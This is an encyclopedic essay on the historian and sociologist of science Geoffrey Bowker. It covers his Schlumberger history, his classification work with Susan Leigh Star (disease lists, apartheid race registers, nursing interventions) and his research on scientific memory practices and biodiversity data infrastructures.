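# Geoffrey C. Bowker: from the history of science to informatics at UC Irvine

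## Who is Geoffrey Bowker, and how did a historian of science come to study information?

Geoffrey C. Bowker is a historian and sociologist of science who studies the databases, standards and classification systems that knowledge depends on. He took a doctorate at the University of Melbourne in 1984, worked in Paris with the philosopher and anthropologist Bruno Latour, and held posts at Keele and Manchester in England before moving to the United States. There he taught at Illinois, San Diego, Santa Clara and Pittsburgh, and ended his teaching career as a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine, where he is now emeritus. In 2024 he won the Society for Social Studies of Science's Bernal Prize for distinguished contributions to his field. In its citation, *Bernal Prize 2024* (2024), the prize committee singled out his first book as pioneering work on information infrastructures.

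That field is science and technology studies (STS), whose members examine how people make science and technology and how the two shape society in turn. *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law 1992), a collection to which Bowker contributed, opens with the collapse of the Cypress Structure, a double-deck stretch of highway in Oakland, California, in an earthquake in October 1989. Explaining the collapse requires both engineering and politics. The highway's concrete pillars had vertical reinforcing rods but no spiral ones. Engineers had worried about this, but the authorities had put off strengthening the pillars because political decisions about spending and taxes had left them short of money.

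Informatics, as Irvine uses the word, is the study of computing together with the people and organisations that design and use it. Bowker studies information infrastructure, meaning the databases, standards, forms, categories and routines that people rely on for other work and seldom notice. *The History of Information Infrastructures* (Bowker, 1996) adopts a list of five properties from Karen Ruhleder and Susan Leigh Star, the sociologist with whom Bowker later wrote *Sorting Things Out*. An infrastructure sits inside other structures; people need not reinvent it for each task; it reaches beyond a single site or occasion; newcomers learn it as they join a community; and it both follows and shapes that community's habits. Postcodes fit this description. They are built into address forms and insurance tables, and people rarely think about them when posting a letter.

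### From geology to Paris

Bowker came to the study of information through the history of geology. His doctorate was in the history and philosophy of science, and one of his early subjects was Charles Lyell, the nineteenth-century British geologist. IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, lists his chapter on the origins of Lyell's uniformitarianism, published in French in 1989 and in English in 1995. Uniformitarianism is the doctrine that processes still at work today, such as erosion and the deposit of sediment, made the earth's features over immense stretches of time. Bowker was also interested in how Lyell wrote history. In a 1992 footnote, he remarks that Lyell, in the *Principles of Geology*, attributes social and ideological motives to everyone who came before him. In this pattern, the founder of a science is presented as simply seeing the facts that his predecessors' prejudices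 hid from them. Bowker found the same pattern in an oil company's patents, and he returned to Lyell years later in *Memory Practices in the Sciences*.

Bowker met Latour in 1980, four years before he finished his doctorate. Latour had just published *Laboratory Life* with Steve Woolgar, a study of how scientists construct facts that became one of the founding texts of STS. According to the Royal Anthropological Institute's *Bruno Latour*, Latour worked from 1982 to 2006 at the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation, part of the École des Mines in Paris. Bowker spent several years there after Melbourne, and in 1987 he and Latour published "A booming discipline short of discipline", a survey of French science studies. In *Science in Action*, one of his best-known books, Latour thanks Bowker for editing the whole text and "debugging" it. Bowker met Star in Paris in 1988, as he recalls in his *Hommage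 to Susan Leigh Star*.

Latour, Michel Callon and others were developing actor-network theory at the École des Mines. Its users explain a fact or a machine by tracing the links among the people, instruments, texts and things that sustain it. They describe all of these in the same terms, without assuming that only the people matter. Bowker used much of the theory but never fully committed to it. In his memoir of Latour, published in 2024 in French as *En souvenir de Bruno* and in English as *Remembering Bruno*, he describes himself as ambivalent about it. He admired Latour's generosity and inclusive way of working, which he contrasts with the defensiveness of most academics. But he thinks Latour left ontology, the question of what kinds of things exist, half explored. Latour also had doubts, at least about the theory's vocabulary. By 1999, according to *Against Networks*, an essay in the journal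 *spheres*, he was suggesting that everyone drop the word "network" because the internet had muddled its meaning.

### What Schlumberger measured

Bowker's work in Paris led to the book *Science on the Run: Information Management and Industrial Geophysics at Schlumberger, 1920–1940* (1994). The title refers to the geophysicists who followed the drillers and worked fast, in secret and in the mud, far from any laboratory.

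Part of the company's early archive was at the École des Mines, which also housed Latour's centre. Bowker described how he gained access to it on the podcast *Cultures of Energy*. The papers included letters between Paris and the field, technical notes, files on lawsuits and interviews with veterans of the firm from the 1970s. A grant from the Fondation les Treilles supported his essay on the patents.

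Conrad and Marcel Schlumberger began after the First World War by prospecting from the surface. Their crews ran a current between two points on the ground, mapped the electrical field and looked for irregularities that might indicate ore or oil. In September 1927 Henri Doll and Roger Jost tried the idea down a well at Pechelbronn, an ageing oil field in Alsace. Bowker (2003) describes the procedure in *Science on the run*, a set of extracts from the book that Jacques Delacour translated into French and annotated. The engineers placed one electrode at the surface, lowered another into the well, passed a current between them and measured the voltage across two electrodes in between. This gave them the apparent resistivity of the adjacent layer, meaning how strongly it opposed the current. A curve of these readings against depth is called a log. Each reading in the well covered a few tens of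 centimetres, whereas a surface reading averaged over several hundred metres of ground.

Oil resists current and water-bearing rock conducts it, so the log could indicate oil, but granite resists current just as well. A second curve, which engineers had at first treated as interference with the first, helped solve this problem. It recorded the "spontaneous potential", a small voltage that arises on its own when drilling mud, the fluid that fills a well during drilling, seeps into permeable layers. A layer that was both resistive and permeable probably held oil.

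Bowker tells this tidy version in his chapter for Bijker and Law, then calls it a fabrication. Doll conceded in a later interview that neither curve measured beyond the rock that the drilling mud had already invaded, where resistivity differed little between an oil layer and a water layer. The logs became useful when someone who knew the field read them. A 1929 note records that when clients asked whether the company could tell oil from water, it answered that it could if they first said whether there was any sand.

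### How a local method became a general one

Schlumberger therefore had a measurement that worked in some places, with local help, but it wanted customers everywhere. Its first attempt to enter the American market, in the second half of the 1920s, went badly. Big American discoveries of the period lay around salt domes, which rival crews could find faster and over wider areas by setting off explosions and timing the returning shock waves. In 1927 one company, Roxana, located sixty-five major deposits this way within months. Logs that showed only resistivity did no better, because Schlumberger tried them in fields where engineers could not match the layers in one well with those in the next.

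The work was easier in the Soviet Union, for both political and geological reasons. Because land was collectively owned, crews could stretch long cables across it without dealing with dozens of owners, and thick, regular beds of clay made good electrical markers. Bowker says plainly that luck played a part. Between September 1929 and October 1930 one crew logged 101 wells and took 35,000 readings, one for each metre, and by 1931 the rate was between 60,000 and 100,000 readings a month. Some of the data went to Paris, where staff compared them with results from experimental models. The contract eventually ended, and the firm's last engineer in the country vanished, but the company had its second curve and experience that no competitor could match.

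From 1929 to 1933, three oil companies produced nearly 98 per cent of Venezuela's oil. They had built a separate world there, with private roads, fenced and floodlit clearings, imported food and canteens that never closed. They barred local people from the roads, but Schlumberger's trucks used them to come at any hour when a driller telephoned. Since the oil companies would not talk to one another, an engineer who logged wells for all of them could learn more about a field than any of them knew, and Schlumberger carefully used this to its advantage.

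By the time Schlumberger returned to the United States, the industry had changed too. In the East Texas field, thousands of small operators had been racing to drain their neighbours' oil until the governor sent in the National Guard. A systematic survey by electrical logging followed, and the large companies planned where to place their wells. In 1938, 98 per cent of new American wells were logged, and Schlumberger had 80 per cent of the business. California made logging compulsory. Spinuzzi (2004), in *Reading :: Science on the Run*, quotes Bowker's comment that once the firm had laid down a natural law, the legislature "laid down a social law to back it up".

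The paper logs themselves helped, because the scales in ohms and millivolts at the head of each one made it look like a reading of fixed physical quantities. Bowker calls the numbers decorative, because nobody needed them to interpret the curves. They made the work look scientific to clients, who over time got used to having the curves whether or not a particular log was useful.

### Patents and company records

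A patent has to describe an invention as a clean break with the past that owes everything to technical insight. That description rests on assumptions historians call "Whig" history, which is a story of uninterrupted progress, and "internalist" history, which explains scientific change by science alone. In "What's in a Patent?", Bowker asks how a company can maintain such an account when none of its own people believe it outside the courtroom.

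His main case is the suit that Schlumberger brought against Halliburton, a well-cementing company that had begun to sell cheaper logs under a patent from a Standard Oil subsidiary. Schlumberger's lawyers argued that Conrad Schlumberger had broken with everything before him and that Halliburton was copying the result. Halliburton's side traced the method back to Cornish tin mines in the 1830s and argued that what Schlumberger's crews did in the field no longer matched the patent. It also showed that a Schlumberger engineer could not interpret a log without knowing where it came from, even though the firm claimed its method was universal.

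In private, the company managed its history carefully. It could have dated the invention to 1921, but an early date would have shortened the life of the patent, so it chose a later one. To protect that date, it bought a rival's patent, which it never used for oil. Most of the staff spoke French, but the company conducted its correspondence in English in case the letters came before an American judge. Its publications were guarded, and the American manager, E. G. Leonardon, advised that they would sometimes have to be "jesuitical and lie by omission". Bowker recognizes that a historian of the firm depends on papers whose writers often had a future court in mind.

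Schlumberger lost the case, but this hardly mattered, because Standard Oil brought its business back once the patents had fallen. Doll took this as proof that Standard Oil had only wanted to break the monopoly. Bowker argues that the patents had protected the firm long enough for it to change how people drilled, until they could not easily do without logs. He compares this with a quarrel between the historians R. H. Tawney and Hugh Trevor-Roper over whether a rising middle class or a declining gentry led the English revolution of the 1640s. If socialists had taken power in Britain, Tawney's Marxist version would have become the accepted one, whoever won the argument in the journals. Schlumberger's version of its own past became true in much the same way, because the company helped to build an industry in which electrical logging looked inevitable.

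### Infrastructural inversion

Bowker calls this approach infrastructural inversion. He explains events through changes in supporting systems such as roads, forms and filing, which most histories of an invention treat as background to the discovery.

Drilling mud illustrates Bowker's method. The mud affected the electrical readings, so its composition mattered to anyone comparing wells. Mud specialists negotiated with the oil companies and geophysicists to settle on a mud with defined properties that reproduced laboratory conditions at the bottom of a hole. Bowker treats this mud, which a conventional history would leave to a footnote about supplies, as part of the reason a measurement from Alsace could hold in Texas, because it made the wells more like the laboratory.

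Bowker also argues that organisation tends to come before knowledge, just as public hygiene came before nineteenth-century medical science and new office methods came before the computer. The Schlumberger dates support this claim up to a point, since the accepted theory of the electrical measurements came some twenty years after the engineers at Pechelbronn began making them.

One objection is that the firm may have won because its instrument improved. It failed in America with one curve and succeeded with two, and no amount of organisation could have created the Soviet clays. In the patent essay, Bowker rejects the view that the method triumphed because it fitted the facts. But he also thinks that a purely constructionist account, in which the company made its method true, gives too little weight to physical and social reality, which both shaped the work and were shaped by it. That is sensible,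 though it leaves open how much of the success was due to the second curve and how much to the roads, the mud and the lawyers. We cannot separate these causes using a single company's history, because everything improved at once.

The book drew readers from several fields. James Bamberg (1995) reviewed it for *Business History Review* and Edward Constant (1996) for *Technology and Culture*. Spinuzzi, who had been an intern at Schlumberger before he researched office work, valued it most for showing how people "bootstrapped" a local method into a universal one. He also writes that the method, strictly speaking, did not work, but he rightly adds that the resistivity log was good at matching layers between wells, and clients paid for that. Delacour, by contrast, points out that after the war new probes and digital computers turned the log into a quantitative estimate of barrels of oil, and he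 regards the result as a true science. Bowker's account stops in 1940, so his evidence bears much more on how the method became established than on why it lasted.

### Keele, Manchester and a science of everything

Bowker went from Paris to the sociology department at Keele and then to the Centre for the History of Science, Technology and Medicine at Manchester, where he directed the National Archive for the History of Computing. LCHC's *Geoffrey C. Bowker*, a biographical page from his later years at San Diego, places his study of cybernetics in this period. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined cybernetics as "the study of control and communication in the animal and the machine" (quoted by Benjamin Peters). Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and corrects the difference, and a person reaching for a cup corrects the position of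 their hand in a similar way. Because one description can cover both, it is tempting to apply it to economies, brains and governments too.

Bowker (1993), in *How to Be Universal*, examines cybernetics between 1943 and 1970, when the discipline was growing very fast and its practitioners claimed, some more boldly than others, to have a new universal science. As in his work on the oil fields, but on a larger scale, he asks how people get a claim to hold everywhere, and he looks at what they did as well as what they believed. He describes rhetorical strategies such as "legitimacy exchange", in which a researcher with a daring claim borrows authority from a second field whose members borrow authority in return. He also traces what cyberneticians thought their universal science meant in practice for relations among the sciences.

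Bowker ends by comparing the cyberneticians' strategies with the "obligatory passage point", the actor-network theorists' term for a place that everyone must go through to get what they want. Schlumberger had made its log into something like this, since an oil company had to hire Schlumberger to learn about its own well. Bowker treats the cybernetic strategy as complementary. The cyberneticians' strength lay in a vocabulary that people in other disciplines could use, rather than in control of a passage point. He was still working on such questions when he left Manchester for the University of Illinois, where he and Star began studying the categories that doctors, nurses and officials use every day.

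## What did Bowker and Susan Leigh Star show about classification?

Bowker taught in the Graduate School of Library and Information Science at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from 1993 to 1998. He was then an affiliate of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications until 1999. Star worked in the same school, where cataloguing was part of the curriculum and colleagues were building some of the first digital libraries. In 1998 Star and Bowker edited an issue of the journal *Library Trends* on how classifications work. In their introduction, they ask how the makers of catalogues and search tools can take account of the words people already use, which requires information scientists to work like anthropologists.

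Star had trained as a sociologist with Anselm Strauss at the University of California, San Francisco, and finished her doctorate in 1983. Strauss studied work, much of it in hospitals, by watching how people divided it up and negotiated over it. He treated an illness as a "trajectory" that patients, families and staff have to manage together over time. Star applied this approach to scientists, and later to people who design and use computers.

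Star's best-known idea came from a study she published in 1989 with the philosopher James Griesemer. They wanted to know how amateur collectors and professional biologists had built up a zoology museum at Berkeley when they cared about different things. A dead bird meant different things to a birdwatcher and a biologist, but both could recognise it as the same bird and work with it. Star and Griesemer called such a thing a boundary object. Several groups use it in their own ways, and it keeps enough of a common identity for them to cooperate without first agreeing on what it means.

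Bowker brought experience with archives and the method of infrastructural inversion he had developed in his work on Schlumberger, while Star had studied everyday work and had a long interest in people who do not fit. She traces that interest to her childhood in Rhode Island, where children asked every newcomer "What are you?" and expected an answer like "half-Portuguese, one-quarter Italian and one-quarter Armenian". Her answer, half Jewish, a quarter Scottish and a quarter English, puzzled them. By 1991 she and Bowker had published a conference paper on the classification of diseases, which became the central case of their book.

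### What a classification system is

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, define a classification system as a set of boxes, literal or metaphorical, into which people put things so that they can do some kind of work. In an ideal system, people would sort by consistent principles, such as date of arrival for letters or descent for a family tree. Each thing would belong in exactly one category. The system would also have a place for everything in its field, including, in botany, newly discovered plants.

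No working system that Bowker and Star had examined met these conditions, and they doubt that any could. Librarians who follow the Library of Congress scheme also put best-sellers on a separate shelf and lock rare books away, so they sort by two principles at once. Doctors disagree about whether a patient has a controversial or stigmatised disease. Completeness can also be too expensive, as when a new species turns up on a valuable building site and people with money at stake would rather not record it.

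Bowker and Star also distinguish Aristotelian from prototypical classification. In Aristotelian classification, a thing belongs to a category if and only if it has certain defining properties. In prototypical classification, people judge how closely a thing resembles a typical example, which is why a robin seems more of a bird than a penguin does. Official schemes are usually presented as Aristotelian, but the people who apply them classify in both ways.

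Things that fit no specific category go into a residual one, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". This makes a system nominally complete, but it groups together cases that may have nothing in common. Designers can reduce the problem by spreading residual categories across the system. The International Classification of Diseases uses "not elsewhere classified" throughout its list but never as a top-level heading, so that uncertainty is not concentrated too heavily in one disease or one part of the world.

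### How a list of diseases keeps its past

In his 1996 article, Bowker traced the history of the International Classification of Diseases, the list that doctors, insurers and governments use to code illnesses and causes of death. One reason for the list was cholera. Pilgrims who caught the disease at Mecca had once died before they got back to France, but by the late nineteenth century they travelled by rail and steamship and could bring it home. Governments therefore needed comparable figures on disease in other countries. In 1891 the International Statistical Institute asked a committee under Jacques Bertillon, head of statistics for the city of Paris, to draw up a list of causes of death. He based it on the one his office used, and the institute adopted it in 1893. The League of Nations took the list over after the First World War and the World Health Organization after the Second, with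 a revision about every ten years.

The list reflected its origins. South African doctors noticed early on that it had too few tropical diseases. It originally had about 200 entries because no more would fit on the large census sheets of the time. In *The Kindness of Strangers* (1998), Bowker finds many traces of this administrative past in the modern version.

Such traces last because epidemiologists want to compare deaths across decades, and changing the categories makes that harder. The fifth revision's editors wrote in 1938 that they had given up many possible improvements to keep the figures comparable and to spare clerks from learning new habits. Officials also destroyed the records of the negotiations behind each edition. Old decisions therefore stayed in the list after the reasons for them had gone.

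The list's developers concede that it is, strictly speaking, only a nomenclature, an agreed set of names. Its compilers sorted some diseases by cause, some by their place in the body and some by the test that detects them, and ethical and political considerations affected other entries. A doctor can sometimes code the same disease in more than one way. Bowker and Star still call it a classification because the people who use it treat it as one.

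A Dutch reform of 1927 shows how much the design of a form can affect statistics on causes of death. Doctors had been reluctant to write shameful causes of death on a certificate that the family would see, so the state let them give the family a tactful diagnosis and send the real one anonymously to the statistical service. Recorded deaths in Amsterdam from syphilis, suicide, cancer and diabetes rose considerably, while those from benign tumours and from secondary conditions such as peritonitis fell, presumably because doctors had begun to report the real causes.

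More detail does not solve the problem. A 1927 manual of simultaneous causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, with 34 million possible combinations. Bowker and Star report that a complete guide to filling in the death certificate would have run to 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Most doctors find filling in the certificate boring and have favourite categories. Precise rules also cannot settle moral disputes. To separate stillbirths from infant deaths, a statistical committee had to define the start of life by attempted breaths and body weight. The definition gave clerks something to count but did not resolve disagreements about abortion.

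Bowker and Star use the word "convergence" for cases where a description becomes true because people have arranged the world to fit it, as with Schlumberger's account of its own past. If doctors record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments, anyone who relies on their records will find only a physical cause for schizophrenia.

### Torque, and race under apartheid

The effects of classification on people are clearest when a category governs a whole life. Bowker and Star begin with tuberculosis patients, who could spend years in a sanatorium while doctors used temperatures, X-rays and their opinion of the patient to decide how much freedom to allow. In Thomas Mann's novel *The Magic Mountain*, a woman who has recovered cannot face leaving, so she dips her thermometer in hot water to raise the reading. The doctors give her one without markings, known as the "silent sister".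 Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the twisting of a person's life when it and the categories officials apply to it pull in different directions.

Their extreme case is South Africa. Two laws of 1950, the Population Registration Act and the Group Areas Act, required officials to assign everyone to a race and used that to decide where people could live and work. The four main groups were European, Asian, "coloured" (the official word for people of mixed descent) and "Bantu" (the official word for black Africans). Officials took their first classifications from the 1951 census returns. Bowker and Star estimate that about 100,000 people applied to be reclassified, mostly without success. An appeal took fourteen months on average. A child waiting to be classed as white could not enter a white school, and attending a coloured one might count as evidence against the family, so some children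 studied by correspondence.

The tests were crude. Officials combed people's hair, felt their earlobes, looked at them in profile and asked whether they ate porridge. In the "pencil test", if a pencil stayed in a person's hair when they bent down, officials judged the hair too woolly for a coloured person. The boards also took statements from employers, clergy and neighbours, because the criterion was "appearance and general acceptance and repute".

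In 1968, officials reclassified 91 people from coloured to white and 136 from Bantu to coloured, all at their own request. They also reclassified 9 people from white to coloured and 29 from coloured to Bantu, but only four of these 38 had asked for it.

Sandra Laing had darker skin than her white parents. In 1966, when she was ten, officials expelled her from her white boarding school and reclassified her as coloured. She could then live legally with her family only if they registered her as a servant. Her parents would not tell her what was happening, and for a long time she put on her school uniform each morning and waited at home. After two years of appeals she was legally white again, but white parents still refused to have her in school with their children. She later became estranged from her family, lived with a black man and applied to be reclassified again so that she could live with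 him legally.

Bowker and Star blame this kind of suffering partly on mixing the two ways of classifying. The law demanded sharp categories, but officials, tram conductors and head teachers judged by looks and reputation, and those in power could use whichever suited them. Occasionally someone else used this to their own advantage. The neighbours of David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, swore affidavits that they accepted him as white, and he received a white identity card. Parliament then amended the act so that a person's admitted descent would count.

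The vagueness of racial categories was useful to apartheid's classifiers, even if it also made classification harder. *Sorting Things Out* cites a 1961 argument by the legal writer Landis that the ambiguity was intentional, because it left individuals to prove what they were. Bowker and Star are at their best when they treat vagueness as a source of power, and less convincing when they describe the whole system as a failed attempt at Aristotelian purity.

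### Making nurses' work visible

The Nursing Interventions Classification is a more hopeful case because nurses built it to describe their own work. Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek led the project at the University of Iowa. Their team listed what nurses do, then revised the list through surveys, focus groups and hospital trials. The original version had 336 interventions in 26 classes and six domains. Each intervention had a label, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. "Cough Enhancement", for instance, covers activities that help a patient breathe.

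Bowker and Star attended the project's meetings and interviewed many of the nurses. Hospitals had usually included nursing in the price of the room, and medical records contained little about it. "I am not a bed!" one nurse told them. With a shared list, nurses could show what they did, compare it across hospitals, study its results and ask for money to do it.

The same list could help a manager to control nurses. Once nursing is divided into named tasks, an administrator can time each one, give those that seem unskilled to cheaper staff and question any time left over. Humour was especially awkward. The designers listed it as an intervention because it helps patients, but nobody could say whether sarcasm counts, when a nurse should stop or what a hospital should pay for it. Leaving it out would have omitted part of good nursing from the record, but including it risked turning a spontaneous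 act into a duty that someone could check.

Bowker and Star describe this as a tightrope between visibility and surveillance. How fine the categories should be depends on who will use them. In an earlier study of a health insurer, Star and Elihu Gerson found that doctors wanted very fine categories so they could bill for each procedure separately, while clerks and administrators wanted coarse ones that were quicker to enter. Nurses had less control over what hospitals did with the information, and they had to make serious concessions about their data before hospitals would include it in computer systems.

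### Why they chose these cases

In May 2020 Bowker told Elen Nas, a visiting researcher at Irvine, that he and Star had avoided "the easy case, like going to psychology", where the values are obvious, and had chosen medical and virus classification because these were harder. Nas (2022) quotes him in *Ethics of Emerging Technologies* as saying that such cases show "how we play our politics through design". He also dates his interest in values in design to this work.

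His recollection matches the book, in which he and Star say they at first avoided the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses because people were already fighting openly over categories such as homosexuality. This was a good research strategy, because if there is politics in a list of causes of death, there is probably politics in many other lists too. Apartheid can't support that general claim in the same way, since people already knew its categories were political. Bowker and Star say they added it for balance, and it shows how much harm a classification can do when the state enforces it.

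### Objections

Readers have disagreed about what kind of theory this is. In a review also titled *Sorting Things Out*, Ross (2000) writes that "social constructivism" would be only a rough guide to the book. Critics of social constructivism usually worry that if people make their categories, no category can be mistaken. Bowker and Star reply that they take no position on whether categories match nature and ask only what categories do, an approach they draw from pragmatist philosophers such as John Dewey. In practice they go further, and their evidence makes more sense if a record can be false as well as harmful. They write that under apartheid "the pure types existed nowhere", and the Dutch certificates are interesting only because the earlier ones were wrong.

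*Sorting Things Out* uses examples from four decades of apartheid to illustrate one persistent mixture of rules and impressions. Historians have added an account of how classification changed over time. *The Book of Life* (2014), an article on the South African population register, traces a shift from "community acceptance" in the early 1950s to descent, established from paperwork, by the late 1960s. This corrects the book's account but also strengthens its argument about infrastructure, because if an official had judged a couple by their hair and their neighbours in 1951, the resulting entry could later serve as documentary proof of their children's race.

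Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports, argued in 2011 that making a boundary object always involves some degree of hegemony, because one group's version tends to prevail. Bowker and Star had already limited the idea to cooperative, fairly equal settings, and said that force and deception work differently. This limit answers the objection for South Africa, but not fully for the nurses, who cooperated with hospitals on unequal terms.

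### Does this tell a designer which categories to choose?

Bowker and Star hoped designers would use their work, and they end with three pieces of advice. Designers should recognise that a classification serves several groups and leave some terms open enough for all of them. They should make sure the voices of the people who made the classification can be retrieved, so that later users can see why a category exists and change it. They should also pay attention to exclusions, especially who ends up in the residual categories.

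All of this is advice about how to run a classification, and it rarely helps anyone choose between sets of categories. Bowker and Star say that every category favours some point of view and silences another, so the fact that a category has consequences cannot count against it. In their American example, people who identified as multiracial marched on Washington in the 1990s to demand a better option than "other" on the census. Many civil rights groups opposed them because they feared that the new figures would reduce resources for black Americans and weaken the evidence of discrimination. In 1997 the government decided to let people tick more than one race. Both sides understood that the categories had consequences, but they disagreed about which consequences mattered more.

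The advice can also conflict with the cases. Open terms help when people want to cooperate, but the open term "general acceptance" gave South African officials more room to humiliate people. It is also impossible to preserve every voice. Bowker and Star admit that making all knowledge retrievable would fail in practice, and the 61-volume manual shows why. A designer therefore has to know first what the classification is for and who will have power over the people in it. Under apartheid, the right answer was to abolish the register, and advice about better categories would not have led to that.

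Later scholars have worked on the steps between criticism and design. In *Provocations of Process in Critical Knowledge Organization Work*, Bullard (2024) argues that the most provocative work in the field now concerns process. She questions the assumptions that a system should hide the labour behind it, have a single authorial voice and leave the people who apply it little room for interpretation. Bowker and Star had similarly argued against hiding the labour when they asked for classifications that keep traces of how they were made.

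### *Boundary Objects and Beyond*

Star died in 2010. That September, *Science, Technology, & Human Values* published her essay "This Is Not a Boundary Object" and, in the same issue, *Reflections from Geoffrey Bowker* (2010). Star thought many readers had reduced the idea of a boundary object to the fact that people interpret things differently. She had also meant the working arrangements that let groups share an object while each adapts it to its own needs. She described a cycle in which administrators turn boundary objects into standards, the standards leave some people in residual categories, and those people begin to make boundary objects of their own.

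Bowker edited *Boundary Objects and Beyond: Working with Leigh Star* (2015) with Stefan Timmermans, who had worked with him and Star on the nursing classification, Adele Clarke and Ellen Balka. The volume reprints essays by Star alongside responses from colleagues, including Griesemer and the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. One essay, from 1991, is about her allergy to onions. Ordering a hamburger without onions at McDonald's meant a long wait, because the restaurant had organised its kitchen around customers who wanted the standard one. Star learned to order the standard burger and scrape the onions off.

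## What did he work on at San Diego, Santa Clara and Pittsburgh?

From about 1999 to the end of 2011, Bowker held posts at three American universities, and at each he studied how scientists store and share data. At the University of California, San Diego, he was professor of communication and chaired the department. LCHC also lists him as adjunct professor of history. He then moved to Santa Clara University, in Silicon Valley, as executive director of its Center for Science, Technology and Society, and held the Regis and Dianne McKenna chair there. He was running the centre by 2006, when Bawden (2006), reviewing his book *Memory Practices in the Sciences*, described the centre's mission as promoting science and technology for the common good. In 2009 the University of Pittsburgh hired him as professor and senior scholar in cyberscholarship, the university's term for digital communication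 and research in academia.

### Three ways of keeping the past

Bowker was already writing *Memory Practices in the Sciences* (2005) at San Diego. He uses the term "memory practices" for the ordinary activities that preserve some of the past, such as writing papers, labelling specimens and filling in database fields. Nobody can keep everything, so the people who set up an archive also decide, often without noticing, what later researchers will be able to ask. Bowker develops this argument through the geology of the 1830s, mid-twentieth-century cybernetics and the biodiversity databases of his own time.

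The geologist is again Lyell, who had to explain why one layer of rock often lies directly on another with quite different fossils. Other geologists took such jumps as signs of catastrophe. Lyell compared sediment to census commissioners who travel through a country province by province and leave a register in each. By the time they return to a province, many of its people have died and others have been born, so the new register differs sharply from the old one even though the population changed gradually. Sediment likewise buries a sample of living things in one place, then settles only in other places for a long time before returning.

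Lyell wrote when European states were collecting far more statistics than before, and he described the earth's past as if it were a government archive with gaps. According to the Social Science Research Council, Bowker argues that geologists and cyberneticians both thought about time in ways that reflected their information technology, which allowed them to treat society and nature together.

The cyberneticians had much less use for an archive. In 1956 the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave the example of a dog that cringes in a corner whenever a car passes. A visitor finds this inexplicable until the owner says that a car hit the dog six months ago. Ashby argued that the visitor needs the story only because he cannot observe the dog's whole present state, which would be enough to predict its behaviour. Bowker calls his chapter on cybernetics "The Empty Archive". Spinuzzi (2009) contrasts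 the "explosive" memory of geology with the "implosive" memory of cybernetics and places biodiversity research where the two meet.

These two cases suggest, but do not establish, that record-keeping shaped what scientists could know. Lyell may have used the census as an analogy only to explain a conclusion he had already drawn from the rocks. The biodiversity case is stronger because we can say what the records leave out and who acts on them.

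The book won the Ludwik Fleck Prize from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) in 2007, according to the society's list of winners, *Fleck Prize 1994*. It also won the American Society for Information Science and Technology's best book award for 2006. The Pitt Chronicle's *Pitt Welcomes New Faculty for Beginning of 2009-10 School Year* (2009) mentions both awards.

### What a biodiversity database leaves out

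Biodiversity researchers combine data from many disciplines, each with its own objects and its own sense of time and place. In "Biodiversity Datadiversity", Bowker (2000) argues that people who merge these databases also build in layers of values that are hard to remove later. They do this through small decisions about which fields a record should have and large ones about how the disciplines fit together.

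A basic record of this kind gives a species, a place, a date and the person who saw or collected it. Suppose a government can afford to protect one of two valleys. The first has a road and a birdwatching club, and the database holds 4,000 records from it, nearly all of birds. The second is hard to reach and has 30 records. An official who counts species will choose the first valley, although it may have more recorded species only because more people went there. Once it is a reserve, more people will visit and add more records.

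A statistician can partly correct for this if the database also records how long people searched and what they failed to find. This doesn't help with a soil fungus that nobody has named, because there is nothing to enter in the species field. In *Good Read*, a short review of Bowker's article, Baker (2001) points out this contrast between "well-counted megafauna" and undervalued microscopic life. A conservation policy that relies on lists of named species will tend to protect large animals that people already like to count.

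According to UC Santa Barbara, Millie Chapman and her colleagues later showed in *Science* that biodiversity data are increasingly concentrated in wealthy countries, while governments rely more on such data to meet conservation targets. This supports Bowker's concern about what gets into the databases, although differences in money probably explain more of the pattern than the design of the records does.

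The form of a record also limits what researchers can do with it later. When taxonomists discover that one species is really two, they can re-examine a museum specimen to decide which it was. They usually cannot do this with a database entry recording that someone saw the animal in 1985. However, biologists now extract DNA from skins that collectors stored long before anyone knew what DNA was, so an archive can also be useful for questions its makers never imagined. Bowker's claim holds best for records that keep only a category and not the thing itself.

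Bowker did not want one central system to solve all this. The blog iPhylo quotes his conclusion that "global panopticons are not the way to go" (a panopticon is a building in which one observer can see everyone). That is reasonable advice for preserving the differences between disciplines, but the official with two valleys still needs comparable figures, and somebody has to decide how to produce them.

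### Ecologists and a data standard

Karen Baker, who wrote the review, managed data for the Antarctic site of the Long Term Ecological Research network, a group of sites funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) where ecologists study the same places for decades. Baker and Bowker joined a one-year study of how the network managed its information, and worked with the sociologist David Ribes and the communication researcher Florence Millerand on related projects.

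The ecologists wanted very long series of measurements, which are useless without metadata, or information about the data. A researcher who compares the temperature of a lake in 1985 and 2005 has to know the depth of each reading and the instrument used. The scientists who took the readings may remember these details, but their successors won't know them unless someone recorded them.

In the early 2000s the network adopted a standard called Ecological Metadata Language, which specifies how to describe a data set so that people and computers at other sites can use it. Millerand, Ribes, Baker and Bowker studied the standard as ethnographers, observing the people involved and listening to how they talked about it. They published their analysis in 2013 as "Making an Issue out of a Standard".

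The network had formally adopted the standard, but the information managers at the sites struggled to put it into practice. They had to fit existing descriptions that suited local projects into a structure that other people had designed. At first each manager's difficulties looked like a private failing. As the managers told one another about them, they developed a shared account in which the standard itself was hard to implement, and the network then had to treat this as an institutional problem. The four researchers took this distinction between private troubles and public issues from the sociologist C. Wright Mills.

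The study covers one standard in one unusually cooperative community, so it cannot show how often standards run into such trouble. But it explains how an organisation can believe it has a working standard when the people responsible for using it know otherwise. Those who decided to adopt the standard had taken the work of the managers at each site for granted, much as hospitals had taken nursing for granted.

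### How infrastructures grow

By then the NSF was funding what it called cyberinfrastructure, the shared computing, data and networks that support science. An influential 2003 report to the foundation had defined it as "hardware, software, personnel, services and organizations". In September 2006 the NSF paid for a three-day workshop at the University of Michigan, where more than thirty historians, social scientists, natural scientists and system developers discussed what the builders of cyberinfrastructure could learn from older infrastructures. Paul Edwards, Steven Jackson, Bowker and Cory Knobel wrote the resulting report, *Understanding Infrastructure* (2007).

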